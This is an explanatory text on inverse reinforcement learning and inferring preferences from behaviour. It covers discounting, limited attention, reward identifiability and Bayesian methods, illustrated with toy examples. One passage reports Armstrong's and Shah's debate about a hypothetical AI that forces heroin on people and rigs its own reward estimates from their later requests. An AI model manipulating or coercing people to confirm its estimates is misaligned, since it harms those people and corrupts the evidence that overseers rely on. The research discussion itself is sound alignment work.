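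Evans and colleagues distinguish two types of hyperbolic discounter: a Naive agent, which wrongly expects to keep its present priorities, and a Sophisticated agent, which predicts that they will change and plans around the change.

Their test case is a small map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store, D1 and D2. Alice sets out along the shortest route to the cafe but eats at D2, which is on the way. If she only wanted a donut, she should have gone to D1, which was closer to where she started. If she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. Beth starts from the same place and heads to the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

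Hyperbolic discounting explains both walks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a donut is worth 4 and a meal at the cafe 9, with k = 1. D1 is four steps from the start, D2 is five, and the cafe is seven by the short route or nine by the long one. At the start, the cafe is worth 9/8 = 1.13, D1 is worth 4/5 = 0.8 and D2 is worth 4/6 = 0.67, so Alice, who is Naive, heads for the cafe by the short route. At the door of D2, the donut is worth 4 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 9/3 = 3, so she goes in. Beth, who is Sophisticated, foresees that she would also stop at D2 if she took the short route. That makes the short route worth 0.67 to her, so she takes the long route, worth 9/10 = 0.9.

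To infer preferences, the observer runs this reasoning backwards. Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its utilities, its beliefs, its type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), its discount rate k and its noise level. They start with uniform probabilities over a range of values for each and apply Bayes's rule to the observed steps. From Alice's walk, they infer that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she would not have set out for the cafe, but not by enough to resist the donut. If the Noodle Shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed.

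Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier episodes suggesting that the agent liked the cafe best. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier episodes and were not told that the agent knew which places were open. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. The program and the participants had the same three leading explanations in each case. False beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking D2 better than D1, ranked above temptation for both. Temptation fits these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, so it needs more support from other evidence.

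In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 27 of the participants (54 per cent) agreed. That is too close to an even split to establish that most people make this inference. It does suggest that many participants did more than count visits, since counting favours the Donut Store. The same program without inconsistent discounting also favours the Donut Store.

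Alice is fictional, so there is no fact about what she wanted, and the experiments can only test whether the program reasons as people do. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment. Still, the Donut Store case shows that the option an agent chooses most often may not be the one it values most.

### Options the agent never considered

All these models assume that the agent considered every available option. Someone who looks only at the first page of hotel search results may miss the hotel they would have liked best. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that wrong assumptions about which options an agent was choosing among can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred rewards.

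If the agent could have overlooked anything, choices reveal nothing, since Ana might take fish simply because she saw nothing else. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, make inference possible again with one modest assumption. Call the options that the agent notices on a menu its consideration set. If an unnoticed option disappears from the menu, the consideration set stays the same. In symbols, where Γ(S) is the consideration set for menu S:

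if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x)

The agent then chooses its favourite option from the consideration set. If it chooses x from a menu, and removing y changes its choice, the observer can infer that the agent had noticed y, because removing an unnoticed option would not change the consideration set or the choice. Since the agent noticed y and still chose x, it prefers x to y.

Suppose Ana now eats at a canteen with a changing menu and makes the choices in the first two columns:

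| Menu | Choice | Noticed, if she ranks pasta > fish > soup | Noticed, if she ranks fish > soup > pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, soup, pasta | Fish | Fish, soup | Fish, soup, pasta |
| Fish, soup | Fish | Fish, soup | Fish, soup |
| Soup, pasta | Soup | Soup | Soup, pasta |
| Fish, pasta | Pasta | Fish, pasta | Pasta |

When offered two dishes at a time, she chooses fish over soup, soup over pasta, and pasta over fish. No ranking can produce this cycle if she notices every dish. Limited attention can explain it in the two ways shown in the last two columns. Both rank fish above soup, but they place pasta differently, so its position remains open. The rule gives the ranking of fish above soup directly. When the canteen takes soup off the full menu, her choice changes from fish to pasta, so she had noticed the soup and prefers fish to it.

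Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that applying this rule repeatedly and combining it with transitivity yields every preference that the choices reveal under their assumption. They also show that ignoring attention can lead to inferring the opposite of someone's real preference. In their example, a shopper looks only at a supermarket's first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts y and z there whenever it has them. It adds x when y sells out, and t only when there is still space. The shopper ranks the products t, x, z, y, from best to worst. She never buys x while y is in stock, and she buys y when only x and y are left, so the cautious rule that Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed for such data ranks y above x. But when the shop has all four products she buys z, when y sells out she buys x, and when z sells out too she buys t. The first change shows that she prefers z to y, and the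 second that she prefers x to z. Together they correctly imply that she prefers x to y.

The observer can use the rule only when Ana's choices change. If her choices are perfectly consistent, she may have noticed everything or only the dish she took each time, so the observer can't infer any preference from the choices alone. The assumption can also fail. On a crowded shelf, removing a product the shopper never noticed may make another easier to see and so change the choice.

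### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Evans and colleagues infer an agent's biases together with its preferences, but they choose the possible biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot learn both an agent's preferences and its rationality from behaviour without assuming something about its rationality.

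Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into its reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that this planner with this reward would behave exactly as the agent does. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add no information.

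At least three very different pairs fit any policy. Applied to Ana, they are:

| Reading | Reward | Planner | How to please her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward | Give her what she would take |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Give her something she would refuse |
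| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces her policy whatever the reward | Nothing makes any difference |

The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so the observer can pair it with any reward function and still account for the behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function. This makes acting on a guess risky, because whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret, the value it loses compared with the best policy, is at least half the largest regret possible.

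In the Boltzmann formula, changing the sign of both β and U leaves βU the same, so an agent that tends to choose what it likes behaves the same as one with opposite tastes that tends to choose what it dislikes. Observers rule out the second agent by assuming that β is positive, which is usually reasonable but isn't learned from the data.

Scientists often deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest, a practice known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument that this does not help goes as follows:

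1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the three pairs in the table with a few more instructions. These pairs are therefore also close to the simplest possible.
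3. Any sensible pair (p, R) has an opposite, (−p, −R), which reverses both the reward and what the planner does with it. The reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the opposite pair needs only a few extra symbols.

A preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude the readings in the table, and it is a weak basis for distinguishing Ana's real tastes from their opposite. If the two reversals add ten bits and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the sensible pair is about a thousand times more likely than its opposite. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and in some languages the opposite pair is shorter. Choosing a language because it gives the right answer would be another way of making an assumption about Ana.

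Every compatible pair predicts the same meals, so an observer who only wants to know what Ana will eat tomorrow can ignore the problem. But an observer who wants to help her do better must decide which of her actions are mistakes. This requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about her rewards or her rationality that does not come from observing her.

Excluding the three pairs by name is not enough. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that hybrids would take their place. For example, Ana could be rational at lunch and indifferent at dinner. A useful assumption has to include some information about which actions count as mistakes.

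### Replies to the result

A critic can accept the proof and still doubt how bad the situation is. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible pair is much more complex than the ones in the table. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. These points show that a sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include them, and the three pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The critic still has to show that brains divide up this way, and that no other division is about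 as short.

The result still holds if complexity is measured differently, for example with a prior that also penalizes slow programs. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, so the penalty does not rule it out, though it might rule out pairs that run the whole policy just to compute a reward.

A more promising reply is to look beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only with four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell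 which reward she had by reading the code. One version estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad.

This is evidence that the action did not contain, but using it requires assuming that a variable with a name like "win probability" represents the chance of winning. Brains present the same problem, and their variables have no labels. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that in Armstrong's view even a perfect model of a brain would not help without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Ana's statements about herself have a similar limitation. "I love fish" is informative if she is sincere, but under the indifferent reading it is just another output of her planner.

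Other researchers make weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a person who learns to act well over time, while an observer who sees only the actions keeps revising an estimate of the rewards. If Ana tries everything in her first month at the canteen and then settles on fish, her later meals are stronger evidence of her preferences. It is easier to believe that people improve than that they already choose well. But this is still an assumption, since an anti-rational learner would settle on the dish she liked least. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the choice model itself from data, in a separate step from learning the rewards, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

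Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful because people routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so those who agree must share assumptions beyond simplicity. The participants who saw temptation in Alice's walk were presumably using some of these assumptions. Finding a small set of them would let a machine infer the rest from data.

Armstrong later argued in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that giving a machine a probability distribution over human preferences leaves most of the problem unsolved. The machine also needs a "bridging law" for how each action should change the distribution. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, he gives the example of someone who keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot at the same restaurant and recommends it to friends. This would normally be good evidence that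 the person likes hot pot, but it is much weaker evidence if the person owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant.

Armstrong warned that a machine that assumes people know what they want and choose it with random errors might give someone heroin, then count the requests for more as proof that it had done the right thing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. He argued that this kind of rigging comes from splitting the machine in two, with one part that estimates rewards by a fixed rule and a smarter part that learns to manipulate the estimate. He recommended cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a single system both estimates rewards and chooses actions, maximizing expected reward under its original probabilities. Such a system can still learn the wrong thing, but it gains nothing by manipulating its own estimates.

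Armstrong answered that a machine could come to force heroin on people without any part of it deceiving another. Suppose the machine learns that people refuse heroin when asked beforehand and want more once they have had it. If it must treat both answers as reports of a true reward, one reward function that fits makes heroin bad for people who were asked first and good for people who were forced to take it. A machine that considers this function plausible may decide that forcing heroin on people is the best policy. Armstrong contrasted this with persuading someone to try strawberries that they will come to love, which seems harmless. Arguing and forcing might look almost the same to a very capable machine, so the bridging law has to include human judgments about the difference.

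Shah then explained that he had meant only to rule out rigging relative to a given prior. He agreed that it would be strange, and probably unsafe, to consider every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational.

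## Finding which preferences the observations leave open

Suppose the observer has the right choice model and has watched Ana for so long that it knows how often she takes each action in every situation. Many reward functions will still fit her behaviour equally well. Together they make up the feasible reward set. If f is the choice model, which turns a reward function into a policy, and π is the policy she follows, the set is

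{R : f(R) = π}

An observer with only a few recordings also has to estimate π, and more data does reduce that uncertainty. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error in the weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But they measure error in the weights only by its effect on behaviour, so an error with no such effect counts as zero, even though no number of demonstrations will remove it.

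### Two explanations for one walk

Ana is standing at junction A in a corridor. If she turns left, she passes a window she likes, which is worth 1 to her, and reaches room B. If she turns right, she passes nothing of interest and reaches room C. She stays in whichever room she reaches, and neither room is worth anything to her. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0, so she should turn left.

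Potential shaping produces other rewards that lead to the same behaviour. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward as follows:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and E[Φ(s′)] is its average potential. Let C have a potential of 10 and the other states a potential of 0.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at A | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
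| Turn right at A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Stay in C | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |

Under the shaped reward, turning right gives a reward of 9 at once and then −1 at every later step. Discounted to the moment of choice, the later losses total 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9. Turning right is therefore still worth 9 − 9 = 0, and turning left is still better. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 turns left 73 per cent of the time under either reward.

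The same cancellation happens on every path. Reaching a state adds its discounted potential, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent's actions don't affect it. But Ana must stay in C long enough for later steps to subtract the 9 she received. If the episode ended as soon as she reached C, she would keep all 9. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require a potential of zero in states that end an episode.

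One reward describes a person who likes the window, while the other describes a very different person, who loves the right-hand corridor but dislikes room C just enough to cancel the pleasure of getting there.

Suppose builders reroute the right-hand corridor so that it also leads to B. Under the original reward, left is still worth 1 and right 0. Under the shaped reward, right is worth 9, because Ana gets the pleasant walk without ending up in C. An observer who inferred the shaped reward would now send her the wrong way.

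### How much behaviour determines

If an agent likes varying its actions for its own sake, and the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, then two reward functions R(s, a) produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang gives this general theorem and credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021). Skalse and colleagues prove a corresponding result for Boltzmann choice.

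Letting the reward depend on the next state leaves more preferences open. Suppose turning right led to B or C with equal probability. A reward of 4 for arriving in B and 0 for C would produce the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for either, because the average is the same. A transition that never happens can have any reward.

Error-free choices leave even more possibilities open. If Ana always turns left, the observer learns that left is better, but if left is worth 1, right could be worth 0.99 or −1,000. If she turns left 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, left must be worth 1 more than right.

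Errors are also informative when people compare short stretches of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann errors determine the reward of every possible transition, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only how the stretches rank. For example, Ana's walks never distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, but comparing a minute in B with a minute in C would. The extra information from errors depends on their following the Boltzmann formula exactly.

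*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the logarithm of each action's probability is itself a reward in the feasible set. In the corridor, this makes left worth log 0.73 = −0.31 and right worth log 0.27 = −1.31. These rewards differ by 1, as required, but they only record how often Ana goes each way, without any theory of what she wants.

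Econometricians usually get a unique answer by fixing the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the researcher supplies its cost. For Ana, the observer might set the rewards for turning right and for staying in either room to 0. The observed frequencies then imply that turning left is worth 1. A different anchor would give a different answer that fits equally well. If Ana dislikes C, setting its reward to 0 will cause errors once the corridors change.

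Machine learning researchers have tried to learn from data how to separate reward from potential. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and builds a reward term and a potential term into the classifier's score. Kang finds that this recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic and sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. The corridor fails the first condition because Ana's reward at A depends on which way she turns.

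### Which uses survive the ambiguity

An observer doesn't need to know the true reward if every feasible reward leads to the same answer to its question. Skalse and colleagues use this to test whether a kind of data is good enough for a given purpose.

Planning in the environment where the observer watched Ana passes the test, because a robot that fetches things for her there will choose the same route under any reward in the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that comparisons between policies are also the same under any of these rewards. Turning left beats turning right by exactly 1 under the original reward, the shaped reward and the record of her habits, so an observer could calculate how much she loses by turning right.

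These guarantees depend on the discount factor as well as the building. If Ana became more impatient, so that her discount factor fell to 0.5, the later losses in C would be worth only 1 at the moment of choice. Turning right would then be worth 8 under the shaped reward but still 0 under the original. Reading the reward as a description of her tastes is also unsafe, because the feasible set contains rewards in which she likes C, dislikes it or doesn't care.

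If the shaped reward of 9 is attached to arriving in C instead of to turning right, Ana does not receive it after the rerouting. But she has never turned right and arrived in B, so the data place no limit on what that transition is worth. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the next state, the inferred reward can be anything for actions whose effects have changed. This is a problem for engineers who learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a real robot, since the two environments never match exactly.

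### Measuring the distance between rewards

To study how errors affect the result, researchers need to measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* classified rewards only as equivalent or different, so it treated a slight error the same as a disastrous one.

Ordinary Euclidean distance is worse. With the four rewards in the table as coordinates, the original and shaped rewards are about 9.1 apart, although they rank all policies in the same order. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for turning left are only 0.02 apart, although they rank the policies in opposite orders.

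The distance introduced in *STARC* (2023) avoids both problems:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that potential shaping, or moving reward between next states without changing the average, can turn it into. Keep the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide that reward by its length, unless it is zero, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

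A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards, including unrelated ones, are about 0.5 apart. The distance gives an upper bound on how much an agent can lose by pursuing one reward when the other is correct.

The distance between the original and shaped rewards in the corridor is 0. After the rerouting it is 1, because the rewards now rank the two turns in opposite orders. A distance between rewards is therefore meaningful only for a particular environment and discount factor.

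### Small errors in the choice model

So far we have assumed that the choice model is exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the STARC distance to study what happens when it is slightly wrong.

Suppose an agent with β = 1 values turning left 0.01 more than turning right. It turns left 50.25 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite preference does so 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that under every continuous choice model, including the Boltzmann model, any error in the policy, however small, can make the inferred reward almost the opposite of the true one. Restricting the rewards to a certain overall size doesn't help, because a large potential can make up that size without affecting behaviour.

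A mistake about such a weak preference arguably does the agent little harm, but the result on discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. If C has a potential of 100, potential shaping with the observer's discount factor gives a reward of 91 for turning right and −9 for every step in C. At a discount factor of 0.91, the discounted losses in C total 91, so turning right is worth 0 and the reward fits Ana's behaviour perfectly. At her actual discount factor, they total only 81, so turning right is worth 10 and turning left 1. A robot that pursued this reward with the correct discount factor would therefore turn right.

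Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated reward. Both errors are likely when the agent is a person, because published estimates of human discount rates vary widely and observers seldom know exactly what an action will lead to. An error in β changes the scale of the inferred reward but not its ranking of policies.

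These results concern the worst case, in which a single bad reward is enough to defeat a guarantee. An observer could exclude implausible rewards in advance, such as one that gives Ana 91 units of pleasure for turning a corner. Skalse and Abate suggest exploring restrictions of this kind, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Experiments by Chan and colleagues suggest that a better choice model should still help, but an observer can't assume that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

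### Narrowing the set

The most direct remedy is to watch the agent in several environments. Skalse and Abate cite Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed that combining environments reduces the ambiguity. Suppose Ana still turns left 73 per cent of the time after the corridor is rerouted so that both turns lead to B. The walk to the left must then be worth 1 more to her than the walk to the right. Since she turned left just as often when the turns led to different rooms, B and C must be equally good to her. The observer still can't tell how much she likes the rooms, but it can reject the shaped reward.

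Several people who want the same thing can also provide more evidence than one, even if none of them acts optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal. They keep only the rewards under which every person's shortfall stays within that person's limit.

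Suppose the values of fish, soup and curry add up to 1. Ana always takes fish and loses at most 0.1 compared with the best choice. Values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are consistent with this. A friend with the same tastes takes soup half the time and curry the other half, and loses at most 0.2. Under those values the friend would lose 0.4, so the observer can reject them. Values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are consistent with both people's choices. The friend chooses badly, but those choices still show that fish can't be much better than the other dishes.

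Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if

ε < α / N

where ε is the newcomer's limit, α is the share of the newcomer's discounted time spent on state–action pairs nobody has visited before, and N is the number of pairs already visited. If the earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the newcomer spends 40 per cent of the time on new ones, ε must be below 0.02. They also give conditions under which enough varied demonstrators recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody comes close to following it. Methods based on maximum likelihood can fail here because they tend to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often.

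The observer may discard the true reward if the limits are wrong, for example if the friend actually loses 0.3. An observer can't judge how badly someone chooses without knowing something about what they want, so the limits are a form of the assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann showed no observer can avoid. A constant reward also passes every comparison, so Kim and colleagues need further criteria to remove such solutions.

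If no more data are available, the observer may still have to choose one reward from the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes three approaches. Some methods use any feasible reward, which may be wrong. Others choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. The paper's own method averages over a bounded part of the set. Since a policy's expected value is linear in the reward, the policy that does best on average is also optimal for the average reward, or centroid. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for this centroid.

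The average depends on which rewards go into it. In the corridor, C could have a potential of 10 or −10. The average of the two shaped rewards is the original reward, so the observer would tell Ana to turn left after the rerouting. If the observer instead averaged the original reward with the reward shaped by a potential of 10, turning right would be worth 4.5 and the advice would be wrong.

Treating all rewards within some range as equally likely can still make some behaviour more likely than others. Suppose Ana can eat at a canteen that serves fish or at one that serves soup and pasta, and each dish is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1. Each dish has a one in three chance of being the best, so before seeing her act, the observer expects her to choose the second canteen with a probability of two-thirds. Lazzati and Metelli regard this kind of imbalance as a bias and design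 priors that make every deterministic policy equally likely, which would give each canteen a probability of a half. But a canteen with two dishes is more likely to serve her favourite, so which prior is neutral depends on whether the observer wants to be neutral about tastes or about behaviour.

### Testing a model in changed situations

Every reward in the feasible set predicts the same behavior in the situations where the observer watched the agent. Holding out some of Ana's walks and predicting them is a good check on the estimated frequencies, but it can't show which feasible reward is right or confirm the choice model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the standard model with random variation can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even if the agent doesn't choose the way the model assumes.

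A better test changes something and looks for a difference between the candidates. For the three rewards in the corridor, the most likely actions are:

| Situation | Original reward | Shaped reward | Record of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | Left | Left | Left |
| Right also leads to B | Left | Right | Left |
| A new door leads from B back to A | Goes back to A | Goes back to A | Stays in B |

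The rerouting exposes only the shaped reward, and the new door exposes only the record of habits. If using the door carries no penalty, someone who likes the window should go back to A and walk past the window again. But under the record of habits, every choice at A has a negative reward, so she should stay where she is. Passing one changed test is therefore limited evidence for a candidate, and the observer should choose changes for which the remaining candidates predict different actions.

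The observer should record its predictions before the test and not change the model until it has the results. Ana has to know about the change, because if she believes the right-hand corridor still leads to C, her choice doesn't test her preferences about the new route. If a prediction fails, the observer can't tell from that alone whether the fault lies in the reward, the choice model or a factor the model omits, such as turmeric.

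### Limits on prediction in new situations

Sometimes the observer has to predict behaviour in a new situation before it can run a test. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer about an AI system in that position. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a causal model of its environment, and it takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model.
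- The observer can see the system's utility, which lies between 0 and 1, as well as its decisions and their circumstances.
- The data cover every available decision.
- The system is grounded, meaning that its internal model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it.

After an intervention that sets some variable to a fixed value, the observer can rule out a decision only if that decision is worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the data.

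In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The observer knows how often each treatment leads to a good outcome and whether the patients have healthy blood pressure:

| Blood pressure and outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
| Unhealthy, good outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Unhealthy, bad outcome | 40% | 40% |

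A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives all of them healthy blood pressure. The observations don't show how the system expects 60 per cent of these patients to respond once the drug changes their blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of the other 40 per cent, whose blood pressure was already healthy, but that doesn't establish that it is the best choice for everyone.

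If all of them do badly, treatment 1 succeeds for 40 per cent of patients, and if all of them do well, for 100 per cent. The range for treatment 0 is 20 to 80 per cent. Treatment 1 could therefore be better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that match the table exactly. Under one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent.

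The data would be more useful if the drug changed fewer patients. Suppose 90 per cent already had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. Treatment 1 would then succeed for at least 90 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 for at most 55 per cent (half of the 90 per cent plus all of the remaining 10). If the assumptions hold, the observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0.

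Weaker assumptions widen the range. In the original example, treatment 1 could be worse by about 0.55 if the system's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The system might also pursue an internal goal that only resembles the utility the observer sees. If a good outcome satisfies that goal at least 90 per cent of the time, treatment 1 could be worse by up to 0.64. If nothing connects the goal to the observed utility, the data do not rule anything out.

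In the medical example, the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve but not how it thinks the world works, while in the corridor example the observer knows the building but not the reward. An observer of people usually has to infer both their goals and their beliefs, so it should expect its observations to rule out fewer possibilities than in either example.

How precisely the change is described also matters. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns that the causes of blood pressure will change, but not how, no amount of earlier behaviour can rule out any decision. Data from related environments can help when the change is specific. For example, if a hospital plans to change both diet and blood pressure, observations from a hospital that has changed only diet can tighten the bounds.

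## Updating the model as observations accumulate

A reward function is either in the feasible reward set or not, which is too coarse a distinction for an observer who has seen only two meals. If Ana sometimes makes mistakes, her choosing fish once doesn't rule out any reward function, but it fits some better than others. The observer can therefore give each candidate a probability and update it after every choice.

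### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The standard method, from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has three steps:

1. Before seeing any actions, the observer gives each reward function a prior probability.
2. When the agent acts, the observer uses the choice model to calculate a likelihood for each reward function, which is the probability of that action if the function is correct.
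3. The observer multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities, and they serve as the priors for the next action.

Suppose the observer is considering three utility functions for Ana and thinks them equally likely. In the order fish, soup, pasta, their values are U1 = (2, 1, 0), U2 = (2, 0, 1) and U3 = (0, 1, 2). Her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. At the first meal in the notes she took fish over soup. Under U1 fish is worth 1 more than soup, so the likelihood is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Under U2 the gap is 2 and the likelihood is 0.88. Under U3 fish is the worse dish and the likelihood is 0.27. Since the priors are equal, the observer only has to divide each likelihood by their sum, 1.88. The second meal, soup over pasta, works the same way but starts from the new probabilities:

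| Function | Prior | Likelihood of fish over soup | After first meal | Likelihood of soup over pasta | After second meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| U2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| U3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

U2 leads after the first meal because it has the largest gap between fish and soup, and drops when Ana takes a dish that it ranks last. The order of the meals does not affect the final column.

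U1 and U2 both rank fish first, so the probability that Ana prefers fish to soup has risen from 0.67 to 0.91. The probability that she prefers fish to pasta is also 0.91, although she has never faced that choice. If she faces it, the observer should expect her to take the fish with probability 0.77, which is lower because she can make mistakes.

Whether she prefers soup to pasta is much less certain, at 0.63. If she made each choice five times, the probability of U1 would rise to 0.98. Assuming she chooses more reliably would have nearly the same effect, since with β = 3 the original two meals give U1 a probability of 0.95. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give β a prior and infer it together with the rewards, rather than fixing it.

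Other questions stay open however many meals are observed. None of the three functions has a value for curry, and none ranks soup first. If soup is Ana's favourite, the probabilities will settle on whichever function fits her meals least badly. A posterior of 0.98 for U1 means that it is much better supported than U2 and U3, but all three could be wrong.

### Too many rewards to list

With sequences of decisions, the observer uses Q(s, a) in place of the utility of a dish and multiplies the likelihoods of all the steps:

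P(actions | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, R)

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis show that the transition probabilities cancel out of the posterior, because they are the same whatever the agent wants.

A table usually can't list every possible reward function because there are far too many, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis explore them with a random search called Metropolis–Hastings. The search keeps one current candidate and draws another from the prior. If the new candidate makes the observed actions more probable, the search moves to it. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the new candidate's likelihood divided by the current one's. Ana's two meals together have a probability of 0.53 under U1, 0.24 under U2 and 0.07 under U3. A search at U2 would always move to U1 if it drew it, but would move to U3 only about 30 per cent of the times it drew it. In the long run, the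 share of time the search spends on each candidate matches the posterior.

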